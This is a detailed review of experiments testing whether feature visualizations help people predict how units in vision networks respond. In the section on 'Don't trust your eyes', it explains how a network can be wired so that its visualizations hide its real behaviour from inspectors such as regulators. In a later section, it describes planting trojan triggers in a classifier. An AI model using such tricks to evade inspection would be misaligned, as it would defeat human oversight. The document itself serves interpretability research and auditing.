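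This fits part of the argument in *Feature Visualization* (2017). The correlates in photographs help people choose between two different scenes, but not between two copies of the same scene with different squares covered. The argument also implied that synthetic images would help more than photographs in the second case, and they didn't. Judy Borowski's dissertation, *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* (2022), which includes both studies, concludes that each claim has to match the experiment.

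### Rules that ignore the unit

Zimmermann and colleagues also worked out how well someone could do by following a simple rule and never looking at the references.

Choosing the copy whose patch is further from the centre is correct 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Choosing the copy whose patch hides the plainer area, measured by how much the pixel values vary, is correct 63% of the time. Choosing the copy whose patch hides less of the area where a model predicts people will look is correct 61% of the time.

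For the remaining rule, three of the authors judged which patch in each pair hid more of the main object. Choosing the copy with less of it hidden gives 63 ± 1%, the average of the three authors' separate scores. In 58 of the 180 pairs, there was no clear main object or the authors were too unsure and divided to settle on one, so the calculation used random choices. When the team combined the three authors' judgements by majority vote, the rule reached 70 ± 2%.

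That is higher than the crowd scored with any kind of reference. The comparison is a little unfair, since a majority vote removes individual mistakes and the crowd's 67% is an average over individuals. Still, somebody who knows nothing about the unit and just keeps the dog or the car visible does nearly as well as somebody who has studied nine feature visualizations. A score of 67%, though well above chance, is therefore poor evidence that a person has understood the unit.

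### How far participants agreed

Two people can both score 67% and be right about quite different trials. To see whether participants answered in similar ways, the team used Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for coincidence. If two people give the same answer in a share p_o of trials, and would do so in a share p_e by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

This has the same form as the share of available improvement. If two people agree on 65% of trials and chance would give 50%, their kappa is 0.15/0.50 = 0.30. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

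The highest value involving participants was 0.40, between people who had seen photographs and the rule based on where viewers look. Pairs of people who had both seen photographs averaged 0.33, pairs with no references averaged 0.28, and pairs who had both seen synthetic images averaged 0.14.

The low agreement among participants who saw synthetic images counts against the idea that these images convey something precise. If the same nine images had taught them all the same cause, they should have given the same answers, but they agreed less than participants who saw no reference images. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that participants know how to read photographs and so take the same information from them, but that each person interprets synthetic images differently.

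People who saw no reference images seem to have relied on a shared intuition about which parts of a picture matter. Their agreement with the rule based on where viewers look was 0.32. This intuition works moderately well, probably because a network trained to label objects also depends on the parts of a photograph that stand out.

### Differences between units

Accuracy varied widely across the 18 units. Participants were close to chance or just above it on most units and did very well on a few. On one unit, in the pooling branch of the second block, they were clearly below chance, so their beliefs about that unit misled them.

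One easy unit, in the eighth block, appears to respond to yellow and black together. The combination is clear in both the synthetic images and the photographs, and it's easy to see which patch hides it. For the difficult unit in the second block, neither the references nor the query photographs make clear what it responds to.

Performance depended much less on the kind of reference than on the unit. A unit that was easy in one condition was usually easy in all five, including the one without references. Performance also varied between photographs for the same unit, but only five people per condition saw each photograph, so part of that variation is noise.

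Accuracy was higher when the two covered copies differed more in activation. The team measured this difference relative to the activation of the uncovered photograph, and found that it varied widely even though every photograph was among those that activated the unit most strongly. The link was clearer in the pooling branch (rank correlation of about 0.5) than in the 3-by-3 branch.

Some of the low scores may therefore come from trials in which there was little to predict. If a unit responds to fur and fur fills the photograph, a square removes about a sixth of the fur wherever it is placed, so a participant who knows what the unit responds to may still have to guess. A feature confined to a small area, such as a dog's eye on a plain background, makes a much better test.

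### Could the experiment have missed a small advantage?

The lack of a significant difference between synthetic images and photographs does not show that they are equally good. The published margins allow a rough estimate of the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect.

Two standard errors are 4 points for the synthetic condition and 3 points for the photographs, so the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points. The observed difference was zero, so the data are compatible with a true advantage of up to about 5 points for either condition.

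The true difference would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 7 points, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. That is as large as the entire benefit of having references. If synthetic images had helped 50% more than photographs, raising accuracy from 60% to 70.5% instead of 67%, the experiment would have detected this 3.5-point difference only about 30% of the time.

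The study does not rule out a modest advantage for synthetic images, but it makes a large one very unlikely. An advantage close to the 19 points by which photographs beat synthetic images in the earlier task would have been obvious. The 2017 claim, taken at face value, suggests a large effect, because people should notice if one kind of picture shows the cause and the other mixes it with its surroundings. For the online repeat of the 2020 experiment, the team had used simulations to choose 130 people per condition, enough to detect an effect half the size of the original. A similar number here would have narrowed the margins of error, but not enough to settle a difference of two or three points.

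### What a covered patch can test

The placement of the patches limits the test more than the number of participants does. To tell whether a participant thinks a unit responds to dogs' eyes or to whole faces, the test would have to cover the eyes in one copy of the image and the muzzle and ears in the other. Instead, the program placed the patches where they gave the lowest and highest activation. For an eye unit, the first patch would cover the eyes, but the second could easily cover grass. A participant who wrongly thinks the unit responds to whole faces would then see one copy with the face partly covered and another with it intact, and would answer correctly for the wrong reason.

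Later work suggests that this happens often. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reused the task with output-layer units from three networks. Each unit stands for a label such as "peacock" or "broccoli". In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the patches as in 2021, and participants who saw no references were right in 83% of trials. The patch that left the activation highest often lay on the background, which made the answer obvious. For the main experiment, they moved this patch to a different object in the photograph or to another part of the same object.

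In the 2021 experiment, people without references scored only 60%, so the problem was evidently less severe for units in the middle of a network, where the important part need not be a whole object. But when one patch lies on the background, the task still can't distinguish a precise idea of the cause from a vague one, and feature visualizations were supposed to provide a precise idea. This makes the equal scores for synthetic images and photographs weaker evidence against the causal claim than they first appear. It makes the low scores stronger evidence, because participants had trouble even though the task often required no precision.

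Zimmermann and colleagues also point out that a square of fixed size and shape can only roughly cover the part of the image that activates a unit. A square 40% as wide as the photograph may hide the dog's eyes, ears and muzzle together. If the photograph contains two dogs, hiding one leaves the other to activate the unit.

A feature visualization also shows something different from what the participant has to predict. *What is Missing?* (2026), a paper on neurons activated by the absence of something, describes feature visualization as an intervention in its own right. In the notation of causal models, the method looks for the image x̃ that gives the highest activation under do(x := x̃), which means replacing the entire input with x̃. The causal claim is true by construction, in the sense that the unit will activate strongly if the network is given this image. Covering a patch is a different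 intervention that removes one part of an existing photograph, so the participant has to know what the unit's activation on that photograph depends on.

A feature visualization can be accurate without helping people predict the effect of covering part of an image. If a polysemantic unit responds to cats and cars, a synthetic image of a cat correctly shows something sufficient for a high activation, but it doesn't help with a photograph of a car. And if a unit activates when something is absent, hiding that thing could raise the activation, but an image that strongly activates the unit gives the viewer little reason to expect this.

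Instead of covering part of an image, an experimenter could add an object, change a colour or swap a texture, and some of these interventions would better distinguish an eye from a face. Experimenters can also intervene inside the network. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) change one feature and turn the result back into an image.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested 18 units in a single network from 2014, using one method of making feature visualizations. They suggested extending the task to more units, other networks and more complex interventions. Each participant saw only one kind of reference, so other researchers could add new kinds without repeating the existing conditions.

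## Nine vision models and less extreme images (2023)

The 2020 and 2021 experiments both used GoogLeNet, a small network from 2014, so their results might not have applied to other networks. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave people the 2020 task for GoogLeNet and eight larger networks to test whether people find units in larger networks easier to understand. They also repeated the task for two of the networks using query images with less extreme activations, which lowered people's scores far more than any change of network did.

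### Why larger networks might have clearer units

The team had two reasons to expect an improvement. The first concerns superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units by using each unit for several features, which makes units polysemantic and harder to understand. A larger network has more units, so it could give more features their own unit.

The second reason is that networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on the same parts of an image, such as the shape of a cow rather than the grass around it. If so, their units should also respond to things that people recognize.

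Neither argument is conclusive. A larger network may also learn more features, in which case each unit would represent as many as before. A network can also give the same labels as people but reach them in a different way.

### The nine networks

The networks differ in size, design, amount of training data and whether their training made them adversarially robust. A robust network resists adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations of the pixels, hardly visible to a person, that make a network give the wrong label.

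| Network | Reason for including it | Synthetic references |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | smallest, with 6.8 million parameters | yes |
| DenseNet-201 | many more layers | yes |
| ResNet-50 | standard for several of the comparisons | yes |
| WideResNet-50 | more channels per layer than ResNet-50 | yes |
| Robust ResNet-50 | adversarially robust | yes |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 400 million training images instead of about one million | yes |
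| ConvNeXt-B | largest, with 89 million parameters | yes |
| ViT-B | a transformer instead of a convolutional network | no |
| CLIP ViT-B | a transformer with 400 million training images | no |

The largest network has only 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Developers had already built a vision model with 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, but had not released it. Zimmermann and colleagues thought including such models would probably not have changed the overall result. The amount of training data varies much more, but the CLIP networks also learned a different task, matching images to captions instead of labels. A difference between ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 could therefore come from the amount of data or from the task.

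### Choosing the units

The team chose 84 units from each network. A program picked a layer at random, with equal chances for all eligible layers, and then picked a unit from that layer. Convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers, so drawing from all units at once would have produced a sample mostly from those layers. The team left out the first convolutional layers because researchers can understand them directly from their weights.

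The number 84 came from a pilot in which the first authors and other members of their lab judged units from GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50. The two networks' average scores differed by 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.15. To detect a difference of that size reliably, the team needed 86 units per network. They also wanted 30 answers per unit, to keep the standard error of each unit's score below 0.10, and 40 main trials per participant. Since 86 × 30/40 isn't a whole number, they settled on 84 units, which required

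84 × 30/40 = 63 participants

for each network and kind of reference image.

The team designed the study to detect a difference of ten percentage points, which they considered practically relevant. It could easily miss smaller differences. If the spread in the pilot holds for all the networks, the standard error of the difference between two networks is 0.15 × √(2/84), or 2.3 points, so a gap of less than about five points may be due to chance.

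### Synthetic images for each network

Researchers had worked out the usual settings for feature visualization on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the best settings vary between networks, and in extreme cases between two units in the same layer. Using the same settings everywhere would have given some networks an unfair advantage, so the team used a program to adjust the two most important settings for each unit.

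One was the number of optimization steps. The program ran at least 2,500 steps and ended once the gradient stopped shrinking. The other was the weight of the term that pushes a unit's synthetic images to differ from one another. A larger weight produces more variety but makes it harder to reach a high activation. The program kept multiplying the weight by ten until the images no longer activated the unit as strongly as the best photograph did. It then searched for the largest acceptable weight in six smaller steps. As a result, every synthetic image activated its unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset.

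This partly answers the objection that synthetic images might have done better in the 2020 study with settings tuned to each layer. But the method's developers had refined it on GoogLeNet, and the team did not revisit all of their other choices, so GoogLeNet may still have had an advantage.

The two transformers had no synthetic condition because the usual method doesn't produce coherent images for them. Other researchers had published a variant that does, but one of its steps adds large amounts of noise to the image. Zimmermann and colleagues objected that this amounts to a random search for activating images. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible again.

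### Participants and their answers

Participants on Mechanical Turk did the task with nine strongly and nine weakly activating reference images. For each unit, the team used ten different pairs of query images and collected three answers per pair.

Only experienced workers could take part. The team discarded the answers of anyone who needed too many attempts at the practice trials, missed more than one of five catch trials, finished in less than 135 seconds or chose the same position on the screen more than 90% of the time. They collected 133,310 answers about 767 units and kept the 76,000 that passed every check. About a fifth of the 43% they rejected came from people who were excluded only because they had taken part before. The scores therefore come from people who were paying attention, and a casual user would probably do worse.

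### No gain from scale

With dataset examples as references, participants chose correctly in about 80% of trials, whichever network the units came from. These examples provided about 60% of the possible improvement over the team's baseline of 50%. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) dispute the ranking of the networks and quote scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B. By the estimate above, a three-point gap is too small to rank one over the other.

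Most differences between pairs of networks were not significant. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B scored lower than GoogLeNet, which led the team to suggest that newer networks sacrifice interpretability for accuracy. The results with dataset examples do not support this, because people's scores showed no dependence on the networks' ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from about 60% to 85%. With synthetic images, people did worse on the more accurate networks, but this might be partly because the visualization method was developed on one of the oldest networks.

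The networks whose decisions most resembled people's did not have clearer units either. This counts against the second reason for expecting an improvement, at least for the kind of understanding the task measures. The evidence against the first reason is weaker because the networks covered a narrow range of sizes. Still, if adding units were enough to make them clearer, an increase from 6.8 to 89 million parameters should have produced some visible gain.

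### Photographs stay ahead of synthetic images

Participants did better with photographs than with feature visualizations for all seven networks tested with both. The 2020 ranking therefore doesn't depend on GoogLeNet, and it held with settings chosen separately for each unit.

The robust ResNet-50 seemed the most likely of the networks to produce helpful synthetic images. The noise that makes regularizers necessary consists of adversarial patterns, and a robust network responds less to them, so its visualizations should be cleaner. Participants scored substantially higher with its synthetic images than with those from the ordinary ResNet-50, and significantly higher than with those from every other network except GoogLeNet. Noise was evidently part of the problem, but even with less of it, synthetic images helped participants far less than photographs did for the same network's units.

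Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. With photographs, their confident answers were correct more often than their less confident ones for almost all the networks. With synthetic images, this was true for two networks at most. So people who studied synthetic images made more mistakes and had little sense of which answers were wrong. People who use feature visualizations without an experimenter to check their answers therefore can't rely much on their feeling of having understood a unit.

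### Differences between units

Scores varied much more between units of the same network than between networks. Some of this variation is noise. If people's true accuracy on a unit is 80%, the standard error from 30 answers is √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or 7 percentage points, so the measured score could easily fall between 65% and 95%. But the spread was wider than noise alone would produce, and Zimmermann and colleagues looked for something that would predict which units people find easy.

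The team found little that predicted how well people would do on a unit. A unit's position in the network made no substantial difference for most of the nine models, but people did better on later layers in the two CLIP networks. The rank correlation between a layer's position and its average score was 0.64 for CLIP ViT-B and 0.39 for CLIP ResNet-50. People did not reliably do better on units whose activation is concentrated in one part of the image, with correlations ranging from −0.24 to 0.14. The team had expected them to, since there would be a definite place to look. How rarely a unit activates was also of little help in predicting scores, although a unit that responds to very few images might seem easier to describe.

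The units that people understood well from photographs were not necessarily the ones they understood well from synthetic images. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.46 for WideResNet-50 and 0.37 for GoogLeNet, but only 0.11 for both ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50. A unit's score therefore depends on the kind of explanation used, and another kind might make different units look clear.

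The team published the answers so that others could continue the search. The first version of the dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability*, appeared in July 2023 with more than 120,000 answers, and the total had grown to 133,310 by the final paper. The dataset records the choice, confidence rating and response time for every answer, and includes the query and reference images. Answers that failed the quality checks are in a separate file.

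The team released the data mainly because such experiments are expensive. This one cost about 12,000 dollars, nearly all of it for participants. Testing each of the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would require more than 200,000 answers and cost about 25,000 dollars, for one small network and one kind of explanation. The team hoped someone would use the data to develop an automatic substitute for participants, as Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel later did in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*.

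### Less extreme query images

As in 2020, the main experiment used extreme query images. For each unit, the team ranked the photographs in ImageNet's training set by activation and took reference images from the top 180 and query images from the next 20. They chose the weakly activating images the same way from the bottom of the ranking. The training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so each query image came from the top or bottom 0.02%.

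The team then repeated the experiment for ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with query images closer to the middle of the ranking, but still took the reference images from the extremes. The last column of this table shows how far above average the stronger query image's activation would be for a hypothetical unit whose activations follow a bell curve.

| Difficulty | Percentiles of the query images | Rank of the stronger one | Standard deviations above the mean |
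|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | the extremes | 181 to 200 | 3.6 |
| Medium | 99th and 1st | about 12,800 | 2.3 |
| Hard | 95th and 5th | about 64,000 | 1.6 |
| Very hard | 85th and 15th | about 192,000 | 1.0 |

With photographs as references, accuracy dropped sharply between easy and medium and continued to fall as the task became harder. With synthetic references, tested only for ResNet-50, accuracy fell almost to chance. The paper shows these scores in a chart without listing the values. The text attributes the drop with synthetic references to the smallest change, to the 99th percentile, but the bar in the chart is labelled "Hard", which elsewhere in the paper means the 95th.

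Because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units in this experiment were the same at every difficulty level. Accuracy declined in much the same way for those 63 alone, so the change of units doesn't explain the decline.

Zimmermann and colleagues call the first step a slight increase in difficulty. The change is slight in percentiles but large in ranks, because the stronger query image moves from about 190th place to about 12,800th. For the hypothetical unit in the table, the difference in activation between the two query images shrinks by more than a third.

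### Knowing the peak but not the slope

ImageNet has 1,000 labels, with about 1,300 training photographs each. If a unit activates more strongly for every volcano photograph than for any other image, its strongly activating references will all show volcanoes. The correct query image in the easy task will also show a volcano, so anyone can match it to the references.

About 12,800 photographs rank above an image at the 99th percentile, as many as ten labels contain in total. If a unit responds to volcanoes, the stronger query image can't be a volcano, because those all rank near the top. It might be a tent whose sloping sides activate the unit a little, and the other might be a bowl of soup. A participant who has correctly learned that the unit responds to volcanoes still has no good reason to choose the tent. They would need to know that the unit also responds weakly to slopes, and nine pictures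 of volcanoes don't show which of a volcano's properties activate the unit without a volcano in the picture.

People can therefore succeed in the easy task while knowing almost nothing about how the unit responds to most photographs. Success in the easy task also did not predict success in the harder ones. Accuracy fell for nearly every unit, but the size of the fall was not strongly related to initial accuracy, so a researcher can't solve the problem by keeping only the units that seem clear from their most extreme images.

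### Whether the harder task is fair

One could object that the harder task tests something the references were never meant to explain. A unit's activations might form several separate peaks, with a small one at the top for volcanoes and another lower down for, say, traffic cones. The references would then come from one peak and the query image from another, and participants would fail because the references explained a different behaviour from the one being tested.

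Zimmermann and colleagues checked for this by plotting how often each activation level occurs, and found a single peak with smoothly falling tails. The harder query images therefore belong to the same peak as the easy ones, and the team expected the unit to respond to similar things in both.

The argument is weaker than it seems. The published plots show 15 units from GoogLeNet, while the harder tasks used ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50. A single smooth peak can also hide several behaviours. If a polysemantic unit responds to cats, foxes and cars, and each group produces a wide range of activations, the ranges overlap and add up to one smooth curve. The 1,300 volcano photographs are only 0.1% of the total, so even a separate peak for them would be hard to see in a plot of the whole distribution.

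The experiment did not measure how much weak activations affect the network's output, so it doesn't show whether people were failing to predict something important. A defender of feature visualizations could also argue that only strong activations matter, and for some units a weak response, like the one to a tent, may be just noise. But the next layer computes a weighted sum of weak and strong activations together, and there are far more weak ones.

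It does show that they fail even on "very hard" pairs, whose two query images are still unusually far apart in activation. Two ImageNet photographs drawn at random have a 4.5% chance (2 × 0.15 × 0.15) of one being in the top 15% for a given unit and the other in the bottom 15%. Pairs as extreme as those in the easy task, where people scored about 80%, would turn up roughly once in 20 million draws.

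## Misleading and improved synthetic images (2023 to 2026)

In the experiments from 2020 to 2023, feature visualizations never helped people more than photographs did, and usually helped them less. Researchers have since studied whether the images are misleading or people can't interpret them, and several teams have tested new kinds of synthetic images with people.

### Matching visualizations to photographs

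To predict a unit's response from a feature visualization, a person must recognize a pattern in it that also occurs in photographs, then judge how much of that pattern a new photograph contains. *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks* (Klein, Wichmann and Brendel, 2023) tested the recognition step more or less by itself. Participants had to match five sets of photographs that strongly activate certain units to those units' feature visualizations.

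If participants match five sets of photographs one-to-one with five sets of visualizations, someone guessing at random will get one match right on average and has a 1 in 120 chance of getting all five right.

Klein and colleagues intended the task to give an upper bound on how interpretable the images are. A person who can't pick out the right photographs on the screen can hardly use the visualization to predict the response to a photograph they haven't seen. The team came to the problem from vision science, where researchers use such networks as models of the primate visual system and would like a feature visualization to describe a unit as a receptive field describes a nerve cell. Their conclusion, which the paper's title states, suggests that at least part of the difficulty is in relating the synthetic image to photographs, before people try to predict anything.

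### A network built to fool its visualizations

A wrong synthetic image will mislead even a person who reads it perfectly. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed how this can happen by deliberately altering networks. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on the relevant data. All their results concern networks and mathematical functions, and they tested no participants.

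Their main example uses two units from the last layer of GoogLeNet, one for feathers (F) and one for donuts (D). They wanted a new unit, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualization shows a donut. To get it, they trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 if the input is a photograph and 0 if it is a synthetic image. This is easy to learn, because the optimization starts from noise and its images look nothing like photographs at any step. They then wired the units together through two more, B and C. With k standing for a very large number, the wiring amounts to

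B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1. The large k pushes B to zero and cancels out in C, so A matches the activation of the feather unit. During feature visualization, E is 0 and C is zero, so A matches the activation of the donut unit. The gradient comes only from the donut unit, so the optimization produces an image of a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated this for every unit in the last layer, giving each unit another unit's visualization. In another version, they replaced the donut unit with a fixed pattern and got visualizations of the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This loss came from the classifier, which is right 99.5% of the time.

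They also produced misleading visualizations without using a classifier. Feature visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the team added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds anything a photograph produces, and then determine what the visualization shows. In one layer of a ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

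A company could hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator who relies on feature visualizations, but it would have to know the regulator's method in advance, and Geirhos and colleagues doubt that this is often plausible. They note that other researchers have manipulated dataset examples too, so switching to photographs would not fully protect the regulator. For ordinary networks, the altered ones prove only that a unit's visualization can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs.

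### Different paths in an ordinary network

To find out whether something similar happens without tampering, Geirhos and colleagues compared how an unaltered GoogLeNet processes photographs and synthetic images. They again used the last layer because it is known what each unit there is supposed to respond to, such as cats for the "cat" unit. If a visualization of that unit shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

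For each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. Write s_same for the average similarity of two photographs with the same label, s_diff for two photographs with different labels, and s_vis for a photograph and a visualization with the same label. Their scale is

(s_vis − s_diff)/(s_same − s_diff)

It equals 1 if the visualization is as similar to cat photographs as those photographs are to each other, and 0 if the visualization is no more similar to them than a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane is.

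The value stayed near zero through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. *Feature Visualization* describes some of the layers with low values as responding to parts of objects, so one would expect a cat visualization and a cat photograph to have something in common there. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images, which is slightly stronger than their check supports. Two photographs resemble each other partly because they share the lighting, smooth surfaces and backgrounds typical of photographs. A synthetic cat lacks these, which lowers its similarity to every photograph. The scale doesn't show whether a cat visualization is more similar to cat photographs than to pizza photographs, so a visualization that scores zero could still contain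 some information about cats. And if a synthetic image separates causes from correlates, it should leave out the sofa under the cat and therefore not activate the units that respond to sofas.

The check also covers only label units in one network, visualized with the 2017 method, while most experiments on people have used units in the middle layers. Still, the low values fit the participants' results. Someone who uses a synthetic image to predict the response to a photograph relies on the network processing the two similarly, and through most of GoogLeNet it evidently doesn't.

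### What the highest point of a function can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method based on finding the most activating image can have a general guarantee, however well it optimizes the image.

They treat a unit as a function f that assigns every possible image an activation between 0 and 1. They also assume a perfect visualization, which gives the viewer the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values. The viewer may then use any rule to predict f for other images.

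A viewer can always predict the midpoint. If the activations run from 0 to 1, a prediction of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. According to the theorem, no other rule guarantees a smaller maximum error. For any rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with exactly the same visualization for which the rule's largest error is at least half the range. The viewer also cannot be sure of telling whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

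A two-pixel image is enough to see why. Let the pixels x₁ and x₂ run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and compare two units:

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The functions f and g both have their highest activation, 1, when both pixels are white, and their lowest, 0, when both are black. Their visualizations are therefore identical. But if only the left pixel is white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

These two units are about as simple as a function of two pixels can be. The theorem also covers neural networks, including normally trained ones, even if the viewer knows that the activation only increases as the inputs increase. A guarantee is possible only under very strong assumptions, such as that the function is constant or is a straight line with a single number as its input. If the viewer knows that the activation changes very slowly from one image to the next, they can at least tell which end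 of the range a new image's activation is closer to.

The theorem shows that successful optimization alone is not a reason to trust a visualization, but it doesn't predict how well people will do in practice. It allows for the worst possible unit and counts the largest error on any image, including images nobody will ever see. Geirhos and colleagues say they could prove the same for other measures of error, with constants that depend on the number of inputs. Participants in the 2020 experiment did much better than chance with synthetic references, so the images were of some use for the units that training actually produces. The theorem also can't explain why photographs help people more, because nine dataset examples also show only a few points of the function.

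Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to come up with hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. They also suggest that developers either stop maximizing activation or build networks whose structure makes the images more reliable.

### Images with the frequencies of photographs

In 2023, Fel and colleagues reused the covered-patch task for label units to test a new kind of synthetic image, made with a method called MACO. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine grain, and each wave has a strength and a position. MACO fixes the strengths at those of a typical photograph and optimizes only the positions, so fine noise can't build up. It can also make the unimportant parts of the image transparent.

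Fel and colleagues compared four groups of participants, who saw images made by the 2017 method, MACO images with the mask, MACO images without it, or no reference images. The units came from ResNet50, VGG16 and a vision transformer (ViT). *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that both MACO groups had significantly higher odds of answering correctly than the group with the older images. Participants found the transformer significantly harder than the other two networks. On deeper networks, MACO helped people but the 2017 method did not.

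Because one group saw no images, this is good evidence that the quality of the synthetic image matters and that a better one can improve people's predictions. But none of the groups saw photographs, and every unit stood for a label. For the "peacock" unit, a participant only had to recognize a peacock in the synthetic image and choose the copy where the peacock was less covered, whereas a unit in the middle of a network may respond to something that has no name.

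### Naming a planted trigger

Dataset examples can only reveal features that occur in the dataset. Images synthesized by optimization might also reveal other features that a network has learned to react to. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether synthetic images help people when the feature is missing from the dataset, which is where these images should have their greatest advantage.

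The team planted 12 trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong label, in a ResNet-50 by adding altered examples to its training data. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that makes the network output "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as the texture of elephant skin; the network labels a photograph redrawn with it "ice cream". The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which tends to get a photograph labelled "cicada". Because the team had planted the triggers, they knew the right answer, which nobody knows for an ordinary unit.

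They then made synthetic images with nine methods. Four were feature visualizations, which targeted either the output unit for the wrong label or ten neurons in the layer before it, and represented the image in one of two ways. The other five came mostly from research on attacks, which looks for something that changes the network's label when pasted into a photograph. For each trojan and method, the team generated 100 images and kept the ten with the best optimization scores.

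A thousand people took part: 100 for each of the nine methods, and another 100 who saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, participants looked at the images and chose which of eight options they resembled, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The wrong options were moderately difficult, with colours or meanings similar to the trigger's.

No single method helped people find the trigger more than half the time. After correcting for guessing among eight options, 50% correct corresponds to

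(0.50 − 0.125)/(1 − 0.125) = 0.43

so even the best methods provided less than 43% of the possible improvement. Feature visualizations that represent the image by its spatial frequencies, as the 2017 method does, gave no convincing sign of success. Visualizations of the output unit did much better when a small network drew the image, and were then among the best four methods. Participants who saw everything at once did best of all, though not by a significant margin. No method was successful in general for the style triggers.

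Visualizing the ten neurons that contributed most to the wrong label helped less than visualizing the label's own output unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that several neurons usually encode a trigger together, and that visualizations of single neurons show much that is unrelated to it. This is discouraging for efforts to understand a model's behaviour by inspecting its units one at a time.

The design makes these scores higher in some ways than they would be in practice. Participants chose from eight options, but someone looking for an unknown fault has no such list. Planted associations also tend to be unusually strong, so real faults may be harder to find. No group answered without images, and the 12.5% expected from random guessing may be too low a baseline. One method produced little more than noise, and the team suspects that participants sometimes picked the right answer because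 the noise happened to resemble it slightly more than it resembled the alternatives.

Casper and colleagues' task tests knowledge of a cause, because each trigger changes the network's output. A person who recognizes the fork in the synthetic images could then predict what happens when someone puts a fork into a photograph. But the study did not ask for predictions about new images, so the task is neither forward nor counterfactual simulation.

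### Clearer pictures and better predictions

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) creates synthetic images by matching the activations of real photographs instead of maximizing a neuron's activation. For a neuron in the middle of a network, it collects 50 crops from training photographs that activate the neuron strongly, records how the activations in earlier layers are distributed across these crops, and adjusts a synthetic image until its own activations have a similar distribution. This discourages the repeated patterns that often fill images made by maximizing activation, because such repetition produces far more high activations than a photograph would.

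The change weakens the original causal argument for synthetic images, since a detail may now appear only because the 50 crops contained it. For example, birds often stand on grass, so the method might well draw grass for a neuron that responds to beaks. To prevent this, the method weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the neuron's response. The resulting images are closer to a summary of dataset examples than to an independent test of what those examples suggest.

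Görgün and colleagues ran two studies on people, which measured different things. In the larger one, 58 volunteers filled in an online form with three parts:

- They read the name of a label and rated from 1 to 5 how well each synthetic image showed it.
- They saw crops that strongly activate an inner neuron and rated how well each synthetic image matched them.
- They saw a synthetic image for a label and described it in a word or a short phrase. A text model then measured how close their description was to the label.

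VITAL did best in all three tasks. In both rating tasks, it received about ten times as many high scores (4 or 5) as the other methods. In the naming task, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than theirs.

These results show that people find the pictures clearer, but not that they can predict anything about the network. The second part favours VITAL by design, because the method builds its image to resemble the kind of crops that participants compared it with. The naming task is more demanding because participants weren't told what they were looking at, but it covered only labels.

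The smaller study, with 42 participants, did test prediction. It followed the covered-patch experiments of Zimmermann et al. and Fel et al., using four label units and nine randomly chosen inner neurons from a ResNet50. The table gives the results for the inner neurons. The reported percentages fit 126 answers per method, or three from each participant, and the middle column assumes that total.

| Synthetic images | Correct | Correct answers out of 126 | Confidence score (maximum 3) |
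|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 95.24% | 120 | 2.43 |
| MACO | 88.89% | 112 | 2.14 |
| 2017 method | 87.30% | 110 | 2.05 |

VITAL again came first, but it beat MACO by only eight answers out of 126, or 6.3 points, which is far smaller than its lead in the ratings. If the answers were independent, this difference would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, so it could be due to chance. However, scores this close to 100% left little room for a larger gap, and participants made fewer than half as many mistakes with VITAL as with MACO.

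Görgün and colleagues report no comparison group without synthetic images, and none with photographs. Their participants scored 87% with images made by the 2017 method, while participants in 2021 scored 67% with that method on the same kind of task, which suggests that the new trials were much easier. In the pilot by Fel and colleagues, people had scored 83% on label units with no references at all. If the baseline for VITAL's inner neurons was also 83%, VITAL's images provided 72% of the possible improvement and the 2017 method's provided 25%. If the baseline was 60%, as in 2021, the shares were 88% and 68%. The ranking is the same in both cases, but without a measured baseline, nobody can tell from these scores how much any of the images helped.

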